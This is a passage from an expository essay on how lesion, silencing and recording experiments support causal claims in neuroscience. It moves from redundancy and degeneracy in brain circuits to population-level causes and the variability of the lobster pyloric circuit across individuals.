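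LIP's contribution remains unclear. Silencing it biased the monkeys' choices but had no consistent effect on their sensitivity, perhaps because LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both options. The compensation was specific to the trained task. At the end of the sessions, two monkeys still tended to ignore treats on the affected side.

Even area MT, whose role in judging motion is well established, can appear to play no part when its neurons are suppressed. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) had monkeys judge the direction of moving dots. On a random half of trials, they used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons with similar preferred directions. They expressed the effect as the change in the percentage of dots moving together that would have shifted the monkeys' choices equally.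 In the first 500 trials of long sessions, the light shifted choices away from the neurons' preferred direction by 3.5 percentage points. Later in those sessions, the shift was only 0.7 points, which could have been chance. Within the first 500 trials, the shift was 4.7 points when the dots were visible for less than about 350 milliseconds, and 0.6 points when they were visible for longer. Weaker suppression did not explain these differences.

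The exact sizes are uncertain, because the analysis includes only trials on which the light clearly reduced firing, and Fetsch and colleagues call their cut-off arbitrary. They also don't know what triggers such rapid compensation. The monkeys earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light, so they could not have learned to ignore the affected neurons by losing reward. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later areas detect the abnormal silence and switch to other sources of information.

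The amount of tissue probably matters here too. The light reached at most half a millimetre, whereas Katz and colleagues silenced a sphere with a radius of about 2.5 millimetres. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on hearing, explains that sparing part of an area can hide its role, but silencing tissue beyond its borders can exaggerate it.

The timing of a test involves a similar trade-off. Testing immediately can detect an effect before other areas compensate, but off-target effects are also strongest then. Waiting lets those effects fade but gives other areas time to take over. Frisch mentions slow-growing tumours that reach several centimetres and whose first symptom is a seizure rather than any loss of ability. No single waiting time avoids both problems, so a result is more convincing if researchers have tested at several.

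### Contribution and dependence

LIP seems to contribute to monkeys' decisions, though they can soon make those decisions without it. Ay and Krakauer (2007), in *Geometric robustness theory and biological networks*, measure a component's contribution separately from the system's dependence on it. The causal contribution is how much the component affects the output of the intact system. Exclusion dependence is how far the output departs from normal once the component is gone and the rest has adapted as well as possible. Robustness to the loss is the causal contribution minus the exclusion dependence.

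The contribution is how much less likely the normal output becomes when the component's value is replaced with a random one from its usual distribution and the other inputs are left as they are. For exclusion dependence, the original rule is replaced with the best prediction of the output from the remaining inputs. The table gives both measures, in bits, for an input B in a system where A and B are each on half the time.

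| Output is on when | Inputs | Contribution of B | Exclusion dependence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is on | Either case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B is on | Independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or B is on | Always equal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one is on | Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one is on | Always equal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An output might be on whenever A or B is on, with A and B always equal. When both are off, the output is off, but giving B a random value would turn it on half the time. The probability of the normal output would then fall from 1 to ½, which counts as a contribution of 1 bit. When both are on, changing B makes no difference, so B's average contribution is half a bit. But if B is removed, A still gives the right answer every time, so the exclusion dependence is zero. Removing B and letting the system adapt would therefore give the same result as if the output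 had ignored B all along.

In the bottom row, the inputs are always equal, so there is never exactly one input on, and the output never changes. B still has a contribution of 1 bit because the measure is based on what would happen if B varied independently, even though it never does.

An input's contribution also shrinks as the number of identical inputs grows. Ay and Krakauer consider an output that copies one of several identical inputs, chosen at random. By their formula, a single input contributes 1 bit, one of a pair contributes 0.42 bits and one of ten contributes 0.07 bits. With two or more inputs, the exclusion dependence on any one of them is zero.

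Exclusion dependence assumes perfect adaptation, so it can differ from the immediate loss. Suppose a neuron receives 1 unit from each of two inputs that are always equal, and fires when it receives at least 1.5. If it loses one input, it can't fire until its threshold drops to 1 or below, so the immediate loss is total even though the exclusion dependence is zero. Temporary silencing comes closer to measuring the immediate loss, while a lesion tested weeks later comes closer to measuring exclusion dependence.

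Neither of Ay and Krakauer's measures would detect a perfectly steady permissive input. The input always has the same value, so replacing it with a random value from its usual distribution changes nothing, and its contribution is zero. If the system can adapt fully, the exclusion dependence is also zero. But silencing the input could still stop the system for hours, because silence is a state it never normally enters.

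### Removing every member of a set

If either of two systems is enough for a task, losing one may not change behaviour. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, point out that scanning healthy people can show that both systems are active, but not that either would be enough alone. They propose alternating between scans and studies of brain damage. For example, a researcher could scan healthy people to find areas that are active during a task, then test patients who have lost one of those areas. If these patients perform normally, scanning them may reveal the area they rely on instead. Patients who have lost both areas should then fail.

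In animals, researchers can make the lesions themselves. Bell and Bultitude describe experiments on the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Electrically stimulating either area makes a monkey's eyes jump. Removing only one area impairs these jumps, called saccades, temporarily, but removing both causes a lasting impairment.

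Such effects are called superadditive because the joint deficit is larger than the separate deficits combined. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020) cite them in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* as something degeneracy can explain. But interchangeable copies would produce the same pattern, so, as with the two fruit-fly genes, a joint deficit doesn't show that the parts differ.

A joint lesion also doesn't show that every part in the set matters. If either A or B alone is enough for a function and C does nothing, removing all three still abolishes the function. To find out that C does nothing, the researcher has to spare one part at a time. The function survives when only A or only B remains, and fails when only C remains.

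People may also differ in which system they use. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) distinguishes cases where one brain has several systems for a task from cases where each person has only one, but which one varies between people. Suppose half of a group uses only area A for a task and the other half uses only B. If everyone lost A, half of them would fail completely and the group's average would fall by half. The average would fall by the same amount if everyone used both areas and each area supplied half of the performance, so the researcher has to look at individual scores to tell these cases apart.

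### When opposite deficits mislead

A patient may fail one task and pass another only because the first is harder. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects mental abilities, therefore look for double dissociations. For example, one patient has more trouble reading abstract words than concrete ones, and another has more trouble with concrete words. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, so many researchers have inferred that the brain has separate components for the two abilities.

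Two tasks can dissociate even if they share all their components. Suppose task 1 receives 3 units of support from component A and 1 from B, while task 2 receives 1 from A and 3 from B. Each task needs at least 2 units. Losing A leaves task 1 with 1 unit and task 2 with 3, so only task 1 fails. Losing B makes only task 2 fail. This is a double dissociation, although both tasks normally use both components.

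In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged an artificial network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the connections that cleaned up a roughly correct meaning had the opposite effect. Concrete words had more features of meaning and so relied more on the clean-up process, but neither set of connections was reserved for one kind of word. The effects also varied between random lesions of the same size in the same place, so a single patient's symptoms may depend partly on which connections happened to be lost.

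In *On Imputing Function to Structure from the Behavioural Effects of Brain Lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the thalamus and the cortex. Losing one area reduced activity in others, and every conventional way of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong areas.

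Young, Hilgetag and Scannell also modelled a known case in which a second lesion undoes the effect of the first. A cat with extensive damage to the visual cortex on one side ignores objects on the opposite side, but may respond to them again after losing the superior colliculus in the undamaged hemisphere. Removing that colliculus from an intact cat would not reveal this effect. By combining lesion effects with knowledge of the connections, they could still work out what each part of a simple network did.

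### Averaging over many lesions

A more systematic approach is to remove many combinations of parts and average the effect of removing each one. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this with their Space Invaders network, using a method that Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. The method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. A part's credit is the drop in performance when it is removed, averaged over every order in which all the parts could be removed one by one.

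Suppose a function works if A or B is present, and its performance is 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. If both are removed in turn, performance drops only when the second is removed, so that part gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each part gets ½. Their credits add up to the full performance, even though removing either part alone has no effect. Similarly, in the eleven-vote example, if the three opponents stay, each of the eight supporters gets ⅛.

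The credits don't reveal everything about how the parts work together, as a comparison with two other functions shows.

| Function needs | Drop if only A is removed | Drop if only B is removed | Credit to A | Credit to B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B get the same credit whether either part is enough on its own or both are needed. The last column distinguishes these cases. It is performance with both parts, minus performance with A alone and performance with B alone, plus performance with neither. Keinan and colleagues measure such interactions as well as the credits.

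The main difficulty is again the number of combinations, which is 2ⁿ for *n* parts, or over a billion for thirty. Researchers can sample the orders at random instead of testing every combination. For thirty parts, a thousand orders require about 30,000 tests. If only A or B matters, this would usually estimate their credits to within about 0.03. That many tests is feasible in a simulated network but not in an animal. Researchers can test a few combinations in the same animal by silencing parts temporarily, and Keinan and colleagues applied their method to data of this kind.

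Averaging does not remove the other problems with lesions. Immediately after silencing, a finch's normal song requires both HVC and Nif, so each would get a credit of ½. A few days after a lesion of Nif, the song requires only HVC, so HVC would get 1 and Nif nothing. Both are correct, but they describe the brain before and after it adapts. Many combinations of lesions also leave the system badly damaged, and a part can get credit for something it does only in that condition.

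### Gene knockouts and separable causes

These methods are easiest to interpret if removing one part leaves the workings of the others unchanged. Interventionist theories of causation have a similar requirement, called modularity. They represent a system as a set of rules, each of which determines one variable from others. Modularity means a researcher can intervene on one variable without changing the rules for the rest.

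The philosopher Sandra Mitchell (2008) questioned this requirement in *Exporting Causal Knowledge in Evolutionary and Developmental Biology*, using gene knockout experiments. An animal may develop normally without a gene because its genetic network reorganises. Ay and Krakauer likewise report that some genetic networks change their connections after losing a key gene. Comparing a reorganised knockout animal with a normal one may therefore reveal little about what the gene normally does. The gene could still be a cause in the normal animal, even though researchers can't change it separately from the rest of the network.

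James Woodward, who developed the best-known interventionist theory, could reply that the rules have not necessarily changed. Suppose gene B is active only when gene A is not, and a trait develops if either gene is active. Knocking out A activates B, so the trait still develops. This changes B's value but not the rule that determines it. In Woodward's theory, A is a direct cause of the trait if changing A would change the trait while all other variables are held fixed. If a researcher keeps B inactive and then knocks out A, the trait does not develop, so A is a direct cause even though knocking it out alone does not change the trait.

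This reply can also cover cases where a rule seems to change. If neurons in HVC lower their thresholds after losing input from Nif, they respond differently to the same signals. But a model can include the threshold as another variable, with its own rule that lowers it after several hours of low activity. The larger model is then modular, although the smaller one was not.

But a philosopher who can add variables whenever modularity fails may be able to defend it for almost any system. Modularity then becomes a standard for a complete model rather than a fact about brains or genomes. Experimenters also rarely know enough to build such a model. Jeurissen and colleagues could not hold the compensating neurons fixed because they didn't know which neurons were compensating for LIP. In the two-hemisphere experiment on mice, by contrast, the researchers knew where to look for the backup and could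 silence it too.

Mitchell's objection is therefore more convincing as a warning about experiments than as a refutation of the interventionist theory. Experimenters could heed that warning by measuring the effect of a knockout before the network has time to reorganise. That may be possible when reorganisation takes hours or days, but in MT compensation seems to begin within a few tenths of a second.

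## Can a pattern across a population be a cause in its own right?

Lesion and silencing experiments test the effects of particular neurons or groups of neurons. But if a thousand neurons drive a movement only through their summed activity, much of the detail in their individual firing rates makes no difference to the movement, and it may be better to treat the sum itself as the cause. Neuroscientists increasingly explain behaviour using variables that describe a whole population, and philosophers have tried to establish when such explanations are legitimate.

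### From the neuron doctrine to mixed selectivity

In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He suggested that perceiving something corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word describes. If he was right, a researcher who knew what made each of those neurons fire could explain most of perception.

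Many neurons don't fit such a description. A cell in the prefrontal cortex may respond to an object only during one task and only after a particular other object. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), the mixture varies from cell to cell, so the cells don't fall into clear categories.

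Suppose a monkey sees object A or object B during a recall or recognition task. Neuron P responds to object A, neuron Q responds to the recall task, and neuron M has mixed selectivity. The table gives their firing rates.

| Situation | P | Q | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, recall | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, recognition | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, recall | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, recognition | 0 | 0 | 10 |

P and M together identify the task, because their rates match during recall and differ during recognition. Their separate averages do not. P's average rate is the same in both tasks, and M's is 5 in both tasks and for both objects, so a researcher who compared averages would conclude that M carries no information about task or object.

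M also lets a simple readout do more. There are 16 ways to divide the four situations into two classes. A readout that compares a weighted sum of P and Q with a threshold can produce only 14 of them, because it can't separate the first and last situations from the middle two. With M as a third input, it can produce all 16.

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported both effects in 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order and then do a recall or recognition test, which made 24 combinations of first object, second object and task. The researchers added noise to each neuron's responses so that its average was the same in both tasks, but the differences between individual combinations remained. After this change, they could no longer tell the task from the population's activity early in the trial, but they could later, once the monkeys had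 more to remember. The analysis kept every neuron and removed only the difference in its average response between tasks, although Hu and colleagues describe it as excluding the selective neurons.

Rigotti and colleagues also estimated the dimensionality of the activity, the number of coordinates needed to specify the population's responses to all the combinations. When they enlarged the population with artificial neurons modelled on the recorded ones, the estimate approached the maximum of 24. Neurons that each responded to only one feature would have given fewer than 8 dimensions.

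Selective neurons still exist alongside mixed ones. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports that some prefrontal neurons in monkeys comparing two numbers responded only to number or only to the decision, and that the decision occupied the same low-dimensional subspace of the joint activity for all the numbers. A subspace is a set of directions, each a weighted combination of neurons' firing rates, such as the sum of two neurons' rates or the difference between them.

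### The argument for population causes

The case for treating a variable of this kind as a cause has three premises.

1. Something can change the population variable.
2. Changing it changes behaviour.
3. Once its value is fixed, it makes no further difference which neurons fire.

The first two premises are enough to make the variable a cause in the interventionist sense. The premise about irrelevance supports the further claim that an explanation can leave out the individual neurons. It comes from Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), where it rests on proportionality and conditional irrelevance.

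Proportionality is about how fully a causal claim captures what an effect depends on. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon pecks at targets of any shade of red and at no others. A scarlet target does cause the pigeon to peck, but "red" is a better choice of variable because the claim about scarlet leaves out that crimson would have worked too. In Woodward's view, proportionality permits the broader variable but doesn't require it, because a list of every shade, specifying which ones lead to pecking, would capture the dependence as well as "red" does.

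A broader variable can replace the details without losing anything relevant to the outcome when the details are conditionally irrelevant. This means that the details and the broader variable both affect the outcome, but changing the details while holding the broader variable fixed does not. For example, the target's exact shade affects the pigeon, since changing scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but changing the shade has no effect as long as the target stays red. Likewise, when a muscle responds only to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, how the neurons divide a given sum between them makes no difference.

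This requirement is strong because every pattern with the same value of the population variable must produce the same behaviour, not just several of them. It also applies to one effect at a time, so details that are irrelevant to one outcome may matter for another.

Woodward allows that irrelevance can be approximate. Given the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, almost all possible arrangements of its molecules lead to the same large-scale behaviour, but a very few don't. *Autonomy generalised* builds on this account and allows some details to matter while others don't. An explanation of behaviour might therefore combine a population variable with facts about a few particular neurons or the timing of their spikes.

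Franklin-Hall (2016) objects in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that proportionality favours explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. A list of every neuron's firing rate seems to let us answer more questions than a sum does. Woodward replies that if only the sum affects the movement, the list adds no information about what the movement depends on. Woodward also compares only explanations that researchers can actually produce, and claims only that the broader one is then no worse.

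To show how proportionality could lead to empty explanations, Franklin-Hall describes a variable that is "on" if the pigeon sees red, has its chin tickled, or has its brain stimulated. This variable covers all three causes of pecking but explains little. Woodward replies that it merges separate variables, since a blindfold would block the effect of the red target but not the effects of tickling or brain stimulation. The same reply would rule out some population variables. In the mice that planned a lick with both hemispheres, "at least one hemisphere holds the plan" would be a poor choice of variable, because researchers can silence each hemisphere separately and the results may differ.

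### Can anyone change a population variable?

A brain–computer interface converts recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor or device. The experimenter chooses the conversion rule, so we know exactly how the activity produces movement, which we almost never know for natural movements. Any change in the combination of firing rates that the rule uses therefore moves the cursor. It is uncertain which combinations an animal can produce.

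Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, trained two monkeys to move a cursor using the activity of 85 to 91 recorded units in motor cortex. At the start of each day, they found the ten dimensions that captured most of the activity the units shared, which they called the intrinsic manifold. They then changed how the activity moved the cursor and observed whether the monkeys regained control.

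Suppose two neurons normally rise and fall together. If a higher sum of their activity used to move the cursor right and now moves it left, the monkey can control the cursor with patterns it already produces. If the cursor instead starts to follow the difference in their activity, the monkey has to produce patterns that it normally doesn't. Sadtler and colleagues tested both kinds of change. In 42 sessions, the new rule used combinations inside the manifold, and the monkeys generally regained control within the session. In 54 sessions, it used combinations outside the manifold, and the monkeys learned little or nothing.

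The two kinds of rule were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes in the tuning of single neurons. If the monkeys could have adjusted each neuron independently, they should have learned both equally well. They did not, which suggests that, at least over a few hours, they could control only a limited set of joint patterns. Some population variables are therefore easy for an animal to change and others are not, although Sadtler and colleagues thought several days of practice might help with the difficult ones.

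In these experiments, however, the monkey changed the activity. A more demanding test is for the experimenter to choose the pattern. Researchers can do this in light-sensitive neurons by shaping a beam of light to hit several chosen cells at once.

*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind in the hypothalamus. While mice watched other mice fight, the researchers identified a direction in the joint activity along which signals seemed to accumulate. They then took the other mice away and used light to reactivate five of the neurons that contributed most to that direction. Repeated two-second pulses, 20 seconds apart, made activity along that direction build up again. Stimulating a few cells can therefore change a population variable, but the experiment doesn't show that this change would have altered the mice's behavior.

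The microstimulation experiments in area MT are better evidence for effects on behaviour, since the current shifted the direction of motion that monkeys reported. But an electrode activates whatever cells are nearby, so experimenters have little control over the pattern.

Light is more precise, but in densely packed tissue the beam can still activate a target's neighbours. *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* (2025) reports that a cell's response fell rapidly when the light was aimed 10 to 30 micrometres to one side, but did not change when it was aimed 20 micrometres too high or low. In *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo*, Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2025) reduce this unwanted activation by measuring how each neuron responds to light nearby and then shifting the beam to spare the neighbours.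 *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* (2026) reports that the method works in the hippocampus of awake mice.

### Do patterns with the same readout have the same effects?

Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, used the same kind of interface to study neural activity that did not affect the cursor. They tested three monkeys, including Sadtler's two. Only two of the ten dimensions moved the cursor, so patterns that matched in those two moved it identically, however much they differed in the other eight. Hennig and colleagues call such patterns redundant, but by Edelman and Gally's definitions they are closer to degenerate, since they could produce different movements under a new rule for the cursor.

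The details are thus irrelevant, by construction, to the cursor's movement at a given moment. Hennig and colleagues asked how the monkeys' brains selected among equivalent patterns. They used activity recorded under one rule to predict activity in the eight ignored dimensions under another.

| Hypothesis about the ignored activity | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| The neurons fire as little as possible | 73.2% |
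| It varies evenly within physiological limits | 56.6% |
| It stays as close as possible to a fixed pattern | 30.9% |
| It varies as it did before, whatever the cursor does | 23.8% |
| The monkey reuses its old pattern for each direction, corrected for the new rule | 17.4% |
| It keeps its old relation to the activity that moves the cursor | 13.4% |

An error of 0% would be a perfect match and 100% a complete mismatch, and the lowest error achievable with the available data was about 6.7%. The last hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of 42 sessions, so the ignored activity depended strongly on the activity that moved the cursor. Even when a dimension stopped affecting the cursor, activity along it varied almost as much as before. The predictions were less accurate for average activity, where they were off by 23.5 spikes per second, compared with an estimated minimum of 6.9.

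The premise that the details are irrelevant is about what would happen if someone changed the ignored activity and held the rest fixed. The cursor would move exactly as before, so this result doesn't refute the premise. But it shows that monkeys don't vary the two kinds of activity independently, so recordings of natural behaviour may be a poor test of the premise. If one direction of activity always rises with another, a researcher who doesn't know the readout can't tell from recordings alone which of them moves the arm.

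The ignored activity might also affect what happens next. Suppose a muscle follows the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and the connections between the neurons add half the difference between the rates to the sum a moment later. Rates of 14 and 6 sum to 20 and differ by 8, so the next sum is 24. Rates of 10 and 10 also sum to 20, but their difference is zero, so the next sum is still 20. Two patterns with the same immediate effect on the muscle can therefore have different effects a moment later. A researcher could add the difference as a second population variable, but the explanation would then need as many variables as neurons. In a larger population, a few extra variables might be enough.

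Preparation for movement is a real example. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (2021) describes evidence that preparatory activity and movement activity occupy separate subspaces, which would allow the brain to prepare a movement without starting it. Two preparatory patterns can then lead to different movements even though neither immediately affects the muscles.

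In other circuits, differences between patterns fade. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) studied a network with a line attractor, a series of stable states arranged along a line. When the researchers briefly inhibited the network with light, its activity moved off the line and then returned to the nearest stable point. If such a displacement halves every second, it falls to an eighth of its original size after three seconds. Behaviour a minute later may therefore depend only on position along the line, while other details of the pattern still matter for what the animal does in the first second. Whether those details are irrelevant depends on the circuit and on when the researcher measures the effect.

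### Information that nothing uses

A researcher may be able to decode a variable from a population even if nothing in the brain uses it. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where many areas contain information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of them predict how the person categorises it.

When Rigotti's monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the researchers could still identify both objects from the prefrontal recordings as accurately as on correct trials, but the dimensionality of the activity was lower. Information about the objects was present, but perhaps no longer in a form that later neurons could combine correctly. This is a correlation, so the loss of dimensionality could have caused the mistakes or resulted from whatever caused them.

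Decoding alone is therefore not enough, but the second premise already requires more. For instance, the low-dimensional decision signal in the number task is a good candidate for a cause, but recordings can't establish that it is one.

A researcher who tries only decoders that compare a weighted sum with a threshold could make the opposite mistake, and conclude that information is absent even though a more complex circuit could use it. For example, a readout that can recognise the whole pattern across neurons P and M can identify the task, but these simpler decoders can't. Each neuron has the same average in both tasks, so any weighted sum of them does too, and it can't always be above a threshold in one task and below it in the other.

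### How many dimensions does neural activity have?

A subspace may also reflect the experiment more than the brain. If a monkey reaches for only eight targets, averaging its neural activity at a given moment across reaches to each target gives eight patterns, which can span at most eight dimensions however many neurons are recorded. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* mentions simple experiments and the wiring of the network as possible reasons that so few dimensions capture most of the activity.

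Wiring seems to be at least part of the reason, since the monkeys had difficulty with rules outside the manifold and failed to produce new patterns even when these would have improved their performance. There is also evidence that the same manifold serves several wrist and grasping movements. But Sadtler and colleagues warned that their estimate of about ten dimensions was not the "true" dimensionality of motor cortex, which probably depends on what the animal is doing.

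Researchers still disagree about how low-dimensional neural activity is. From the early 2000s, many found that a few components captured most of the activity of dozens or hundreds of neurons. More recent recordings from large populations in mice suggest that all or nearly all of the neurons are needed to capture the population's responses. Activity in motor cortex also has more dimensions during varied movements than during simple reaches. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) describes high dimensionality as an advantage because it lets a population represent several variables with little interference between them.

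Perich (2026) argues in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* that these findings probably don't conflict, because researchers use "dimensionality" to mean different things. Ambient dimensionality is the number of recorded neurons. Embedding dimensionality is the number of straight axes needed to contain their activity. Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the shape that the activity forms.

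The eight neurons with cosine tuning have an ambient dimensionality of 8. As the direction of movement changes, their joint activity traces a circle, which lies in a flat plane, so the embedding dimensionality is 2. One number, the direction, specifies a position on the circle, so the intrinsic dimensionality is 1. With narrower tuning, the loop would bend through more dimensions, but one number would still specify a position on it.

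Perich's example from a real brain is grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as a rat explores. The activity of hundreds of these cells occupied about six dimensions (the embedding dimension), but within them it formed the surface of a doughnut, which has two (the intrinsic dimension). Perich takes no position on whether any particular brain area is low-dimensional, but expects both embedding and intrinsic dimensions to be higher than early experiments suggested.

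Perich's distinction resolves much of the apparent conflict, but these numbers don't identify which population variables are causes. Researchers usually look for the directions in which activity varies most, and those may have no effect on the behaviour. Most of the dimensions in Hennig's experiment had no effect on the cursor. Conversely, a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation could drive a muscle. The argument for population causes requires that the behaviour depend on a small number of variables, which is possible even if the activity has thousands of dimensions.

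### Populations and the neurons in them

A more philosophical objection is that nobody can change a population variable without changing neurons. If the neurons' firing is already enough to produce the movement, the population variable seems to contribute nothing further. Philosophers call the general form of this objection the causal exclusion argument and discuss it mostly in connection with mental causes, as Woodward (2008) does in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*.

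The objection is right that a population variable is not an additional force. When two neurons fire at 14 and 6 spikes per second, their sum of 20 adds no influence beyond that of the two rates. But the claim that the rates caused a movement and the claim that the sum did can both be true, because the sum and the rates are not fully distinct variables. Woodward counts variables as fully distinct only if every combination of their values is possible, and rates of 14 and 6 can't have a sum of 25. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, go further, holding that the claim about the sum can exclude the one about the rates. Woodward does not, and the case for population explanations doesn't require it.

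The objection raises a more practical difficulty, because there are many ways to set a population variable to a given value. An experimenter could raise the sum from 20 to 30 by adding 10 to either neuron or 5 to each. If all these changes have the same effect on the movement, it makes sense to speak of the effect of raising the sum. If one of the neurons also excites another muscle, the effect depends on how the experimenter raises the sum, and "raising the sum" describes several different interventions. Conditional irrelevance therefore gives a population variable a definite effect and also allows an explanation to leave the neurons out.

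Researchers can test this by using patterned light to produce the same value of the population variable with different sets of cells. In the hypothalamus experiment, they chose five neurons that contributed strongly to that variable. They could usefully compare this with producing the same change through twenty weak contributors, to see whether the same activity, and eventually the same behaviour, followed.

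## What can be explained when no two working circuits are alike?

Two animals can produce the same behaviour with circuits whose connections differ greatly in strength. This is degeneracy between individuals, whereas earlier sections described spare parts and backups within a single brain. It creates a separate problem, because even a complete and correct explanation of one animal's circuit may not apply to another's.

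### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

A cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion produces the rhythms that move the muscles of a lobster's stomach. Neuroscientists like to study it because it has few neurons, they have mapped its wiring, and they can find the same named neurons in every animal. In one of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, a group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst, followed by the LP neuron and then the PY neurons. The pacemakers inhibit the LP and PY neurons, which rebound and fire when the inhibition ends.

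Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations of cells. Four of the synapses could each have five strengths and the other three could each have six, from zero up to a strength that practically overrides the receiving cell. That makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses, and 20,250,000 circuits in total.

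The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of these circuits (20%). For a stricter test, Prinz and her co-authors measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, in recordings of 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits (2.2%), all 15 features fell within the lobsters' normal range.

The circuits that passed this test included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, whose conductance (how easily current flows) exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the working circuits, although the simulation went up to 100. This synapse is also weak in the real circuit. Prinz and colleagues also used a much narrower target, collecting 633 circuits that matched one particular rhythm to within 10% on every feature, and most synapses still covered the whole range.

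Almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test, so not just any combination works. In a working circuit, how strong one synapse can be depends on the others. The pacemakers inhibit the LP and PY neurons through both fast and slow synapses. In the working circuits, LP tended to receive strong fast inhibition and weak slow inhibition, while PY tended to receive strong slow inhibition. LP therefore recovers from inhibition sooner than PY and fires first. Experiments on real ganglia had suggested the same arrangement.

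Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. On its own, it shows only that lobsters could differ this much, and the percentages depend on which strengths the modellers chose to include. But Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that in real animals many important parameters of the ganglion vary two- to sixfold. That is less than the range in the simulation, but still a lot for circuits that do the same job.

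Similar variety appears in other models, which suggests that it is not just a product of the 2004 grid. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes pyloric circuits that researchers evolved in a computer. The circuits had similar rhythms, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. Some parameters may be more constrained than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports simulations in which changes to the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes to the cells' own conductances.

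### When the average animal doesn't work

A researcher might build a model of a circuit by measuring its parameters in several animals and averaging them. In 2002, Golowasch, Goldman, Abbott and Marder reported that this can fail even for a model of a single neuron. As an invented example of how it can fail, suppose a circuit produces a normal rhythm whenever the product of two conductances is between 13 and 19.

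| Animal | First conductance | Second conductance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Model built from averages | 4.7 | 4.7 | 21.8 |

All three animals have a normal rhythm, but the model built from their averages does not, because the working combinations lie along a curve and the average falls to one side of it. If the rhythm had required a fixed sum instead of a fixed product, the combinations would lie on a straight line and the average would work. A researcher can't tell which case applies without looking at individual animals.

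Measuring the two conductances in different animals would be even worse. The researcher would learn that each ranges from 2 to 8, but not that one is high when the other is low. A circuit with both conductances at 8 would look normal on each measure, although their product is 64.

*Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) makes this a general criticism of neuroscience. Researchers who average their measurements usually assume that one function, *y* = *f*(*x*), holds for every animal and that variation is error. Bernard argues that they should write *y* = *f*ᵢ(*x*), with a separate function for each individual *i*. In Bernard's example, an imprecise machine computing the square root of 4 gives half its answers near 2 and half near −2. The average is close to 0, far from any answer the machine gives.

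Averages can also hide how individuals respond to a treatment. Suppose a drug removes one unit of the first conductance in the table. The product falls to 8 in animal A, 12 in B and 14 in C, so only C keeps its rhythm. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* (Rathour and Narayanan, 2019) describes a similar case in real neurons. Some neurons resonate, meaning they respond most strongly to input at a particular frequency, and either of two kinds of ion channel can produce this resonance. Removing one kind abolishes the resonance in a neuron that has only that kind, but not in a neuron that has both.

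Comparing groups can also mislead. Bernard imagines describing each brain by three measurements and finding that all brains with normal vision lie on the surface of a sphere. Brains without epilepsy cluster near the north pole and brains with epilepsy near the south pole. A statistical test would find a large difference between the groups, even though both see normally. Averaging all the brains would give a point inside the sphere, where there are no brains with normal vision.

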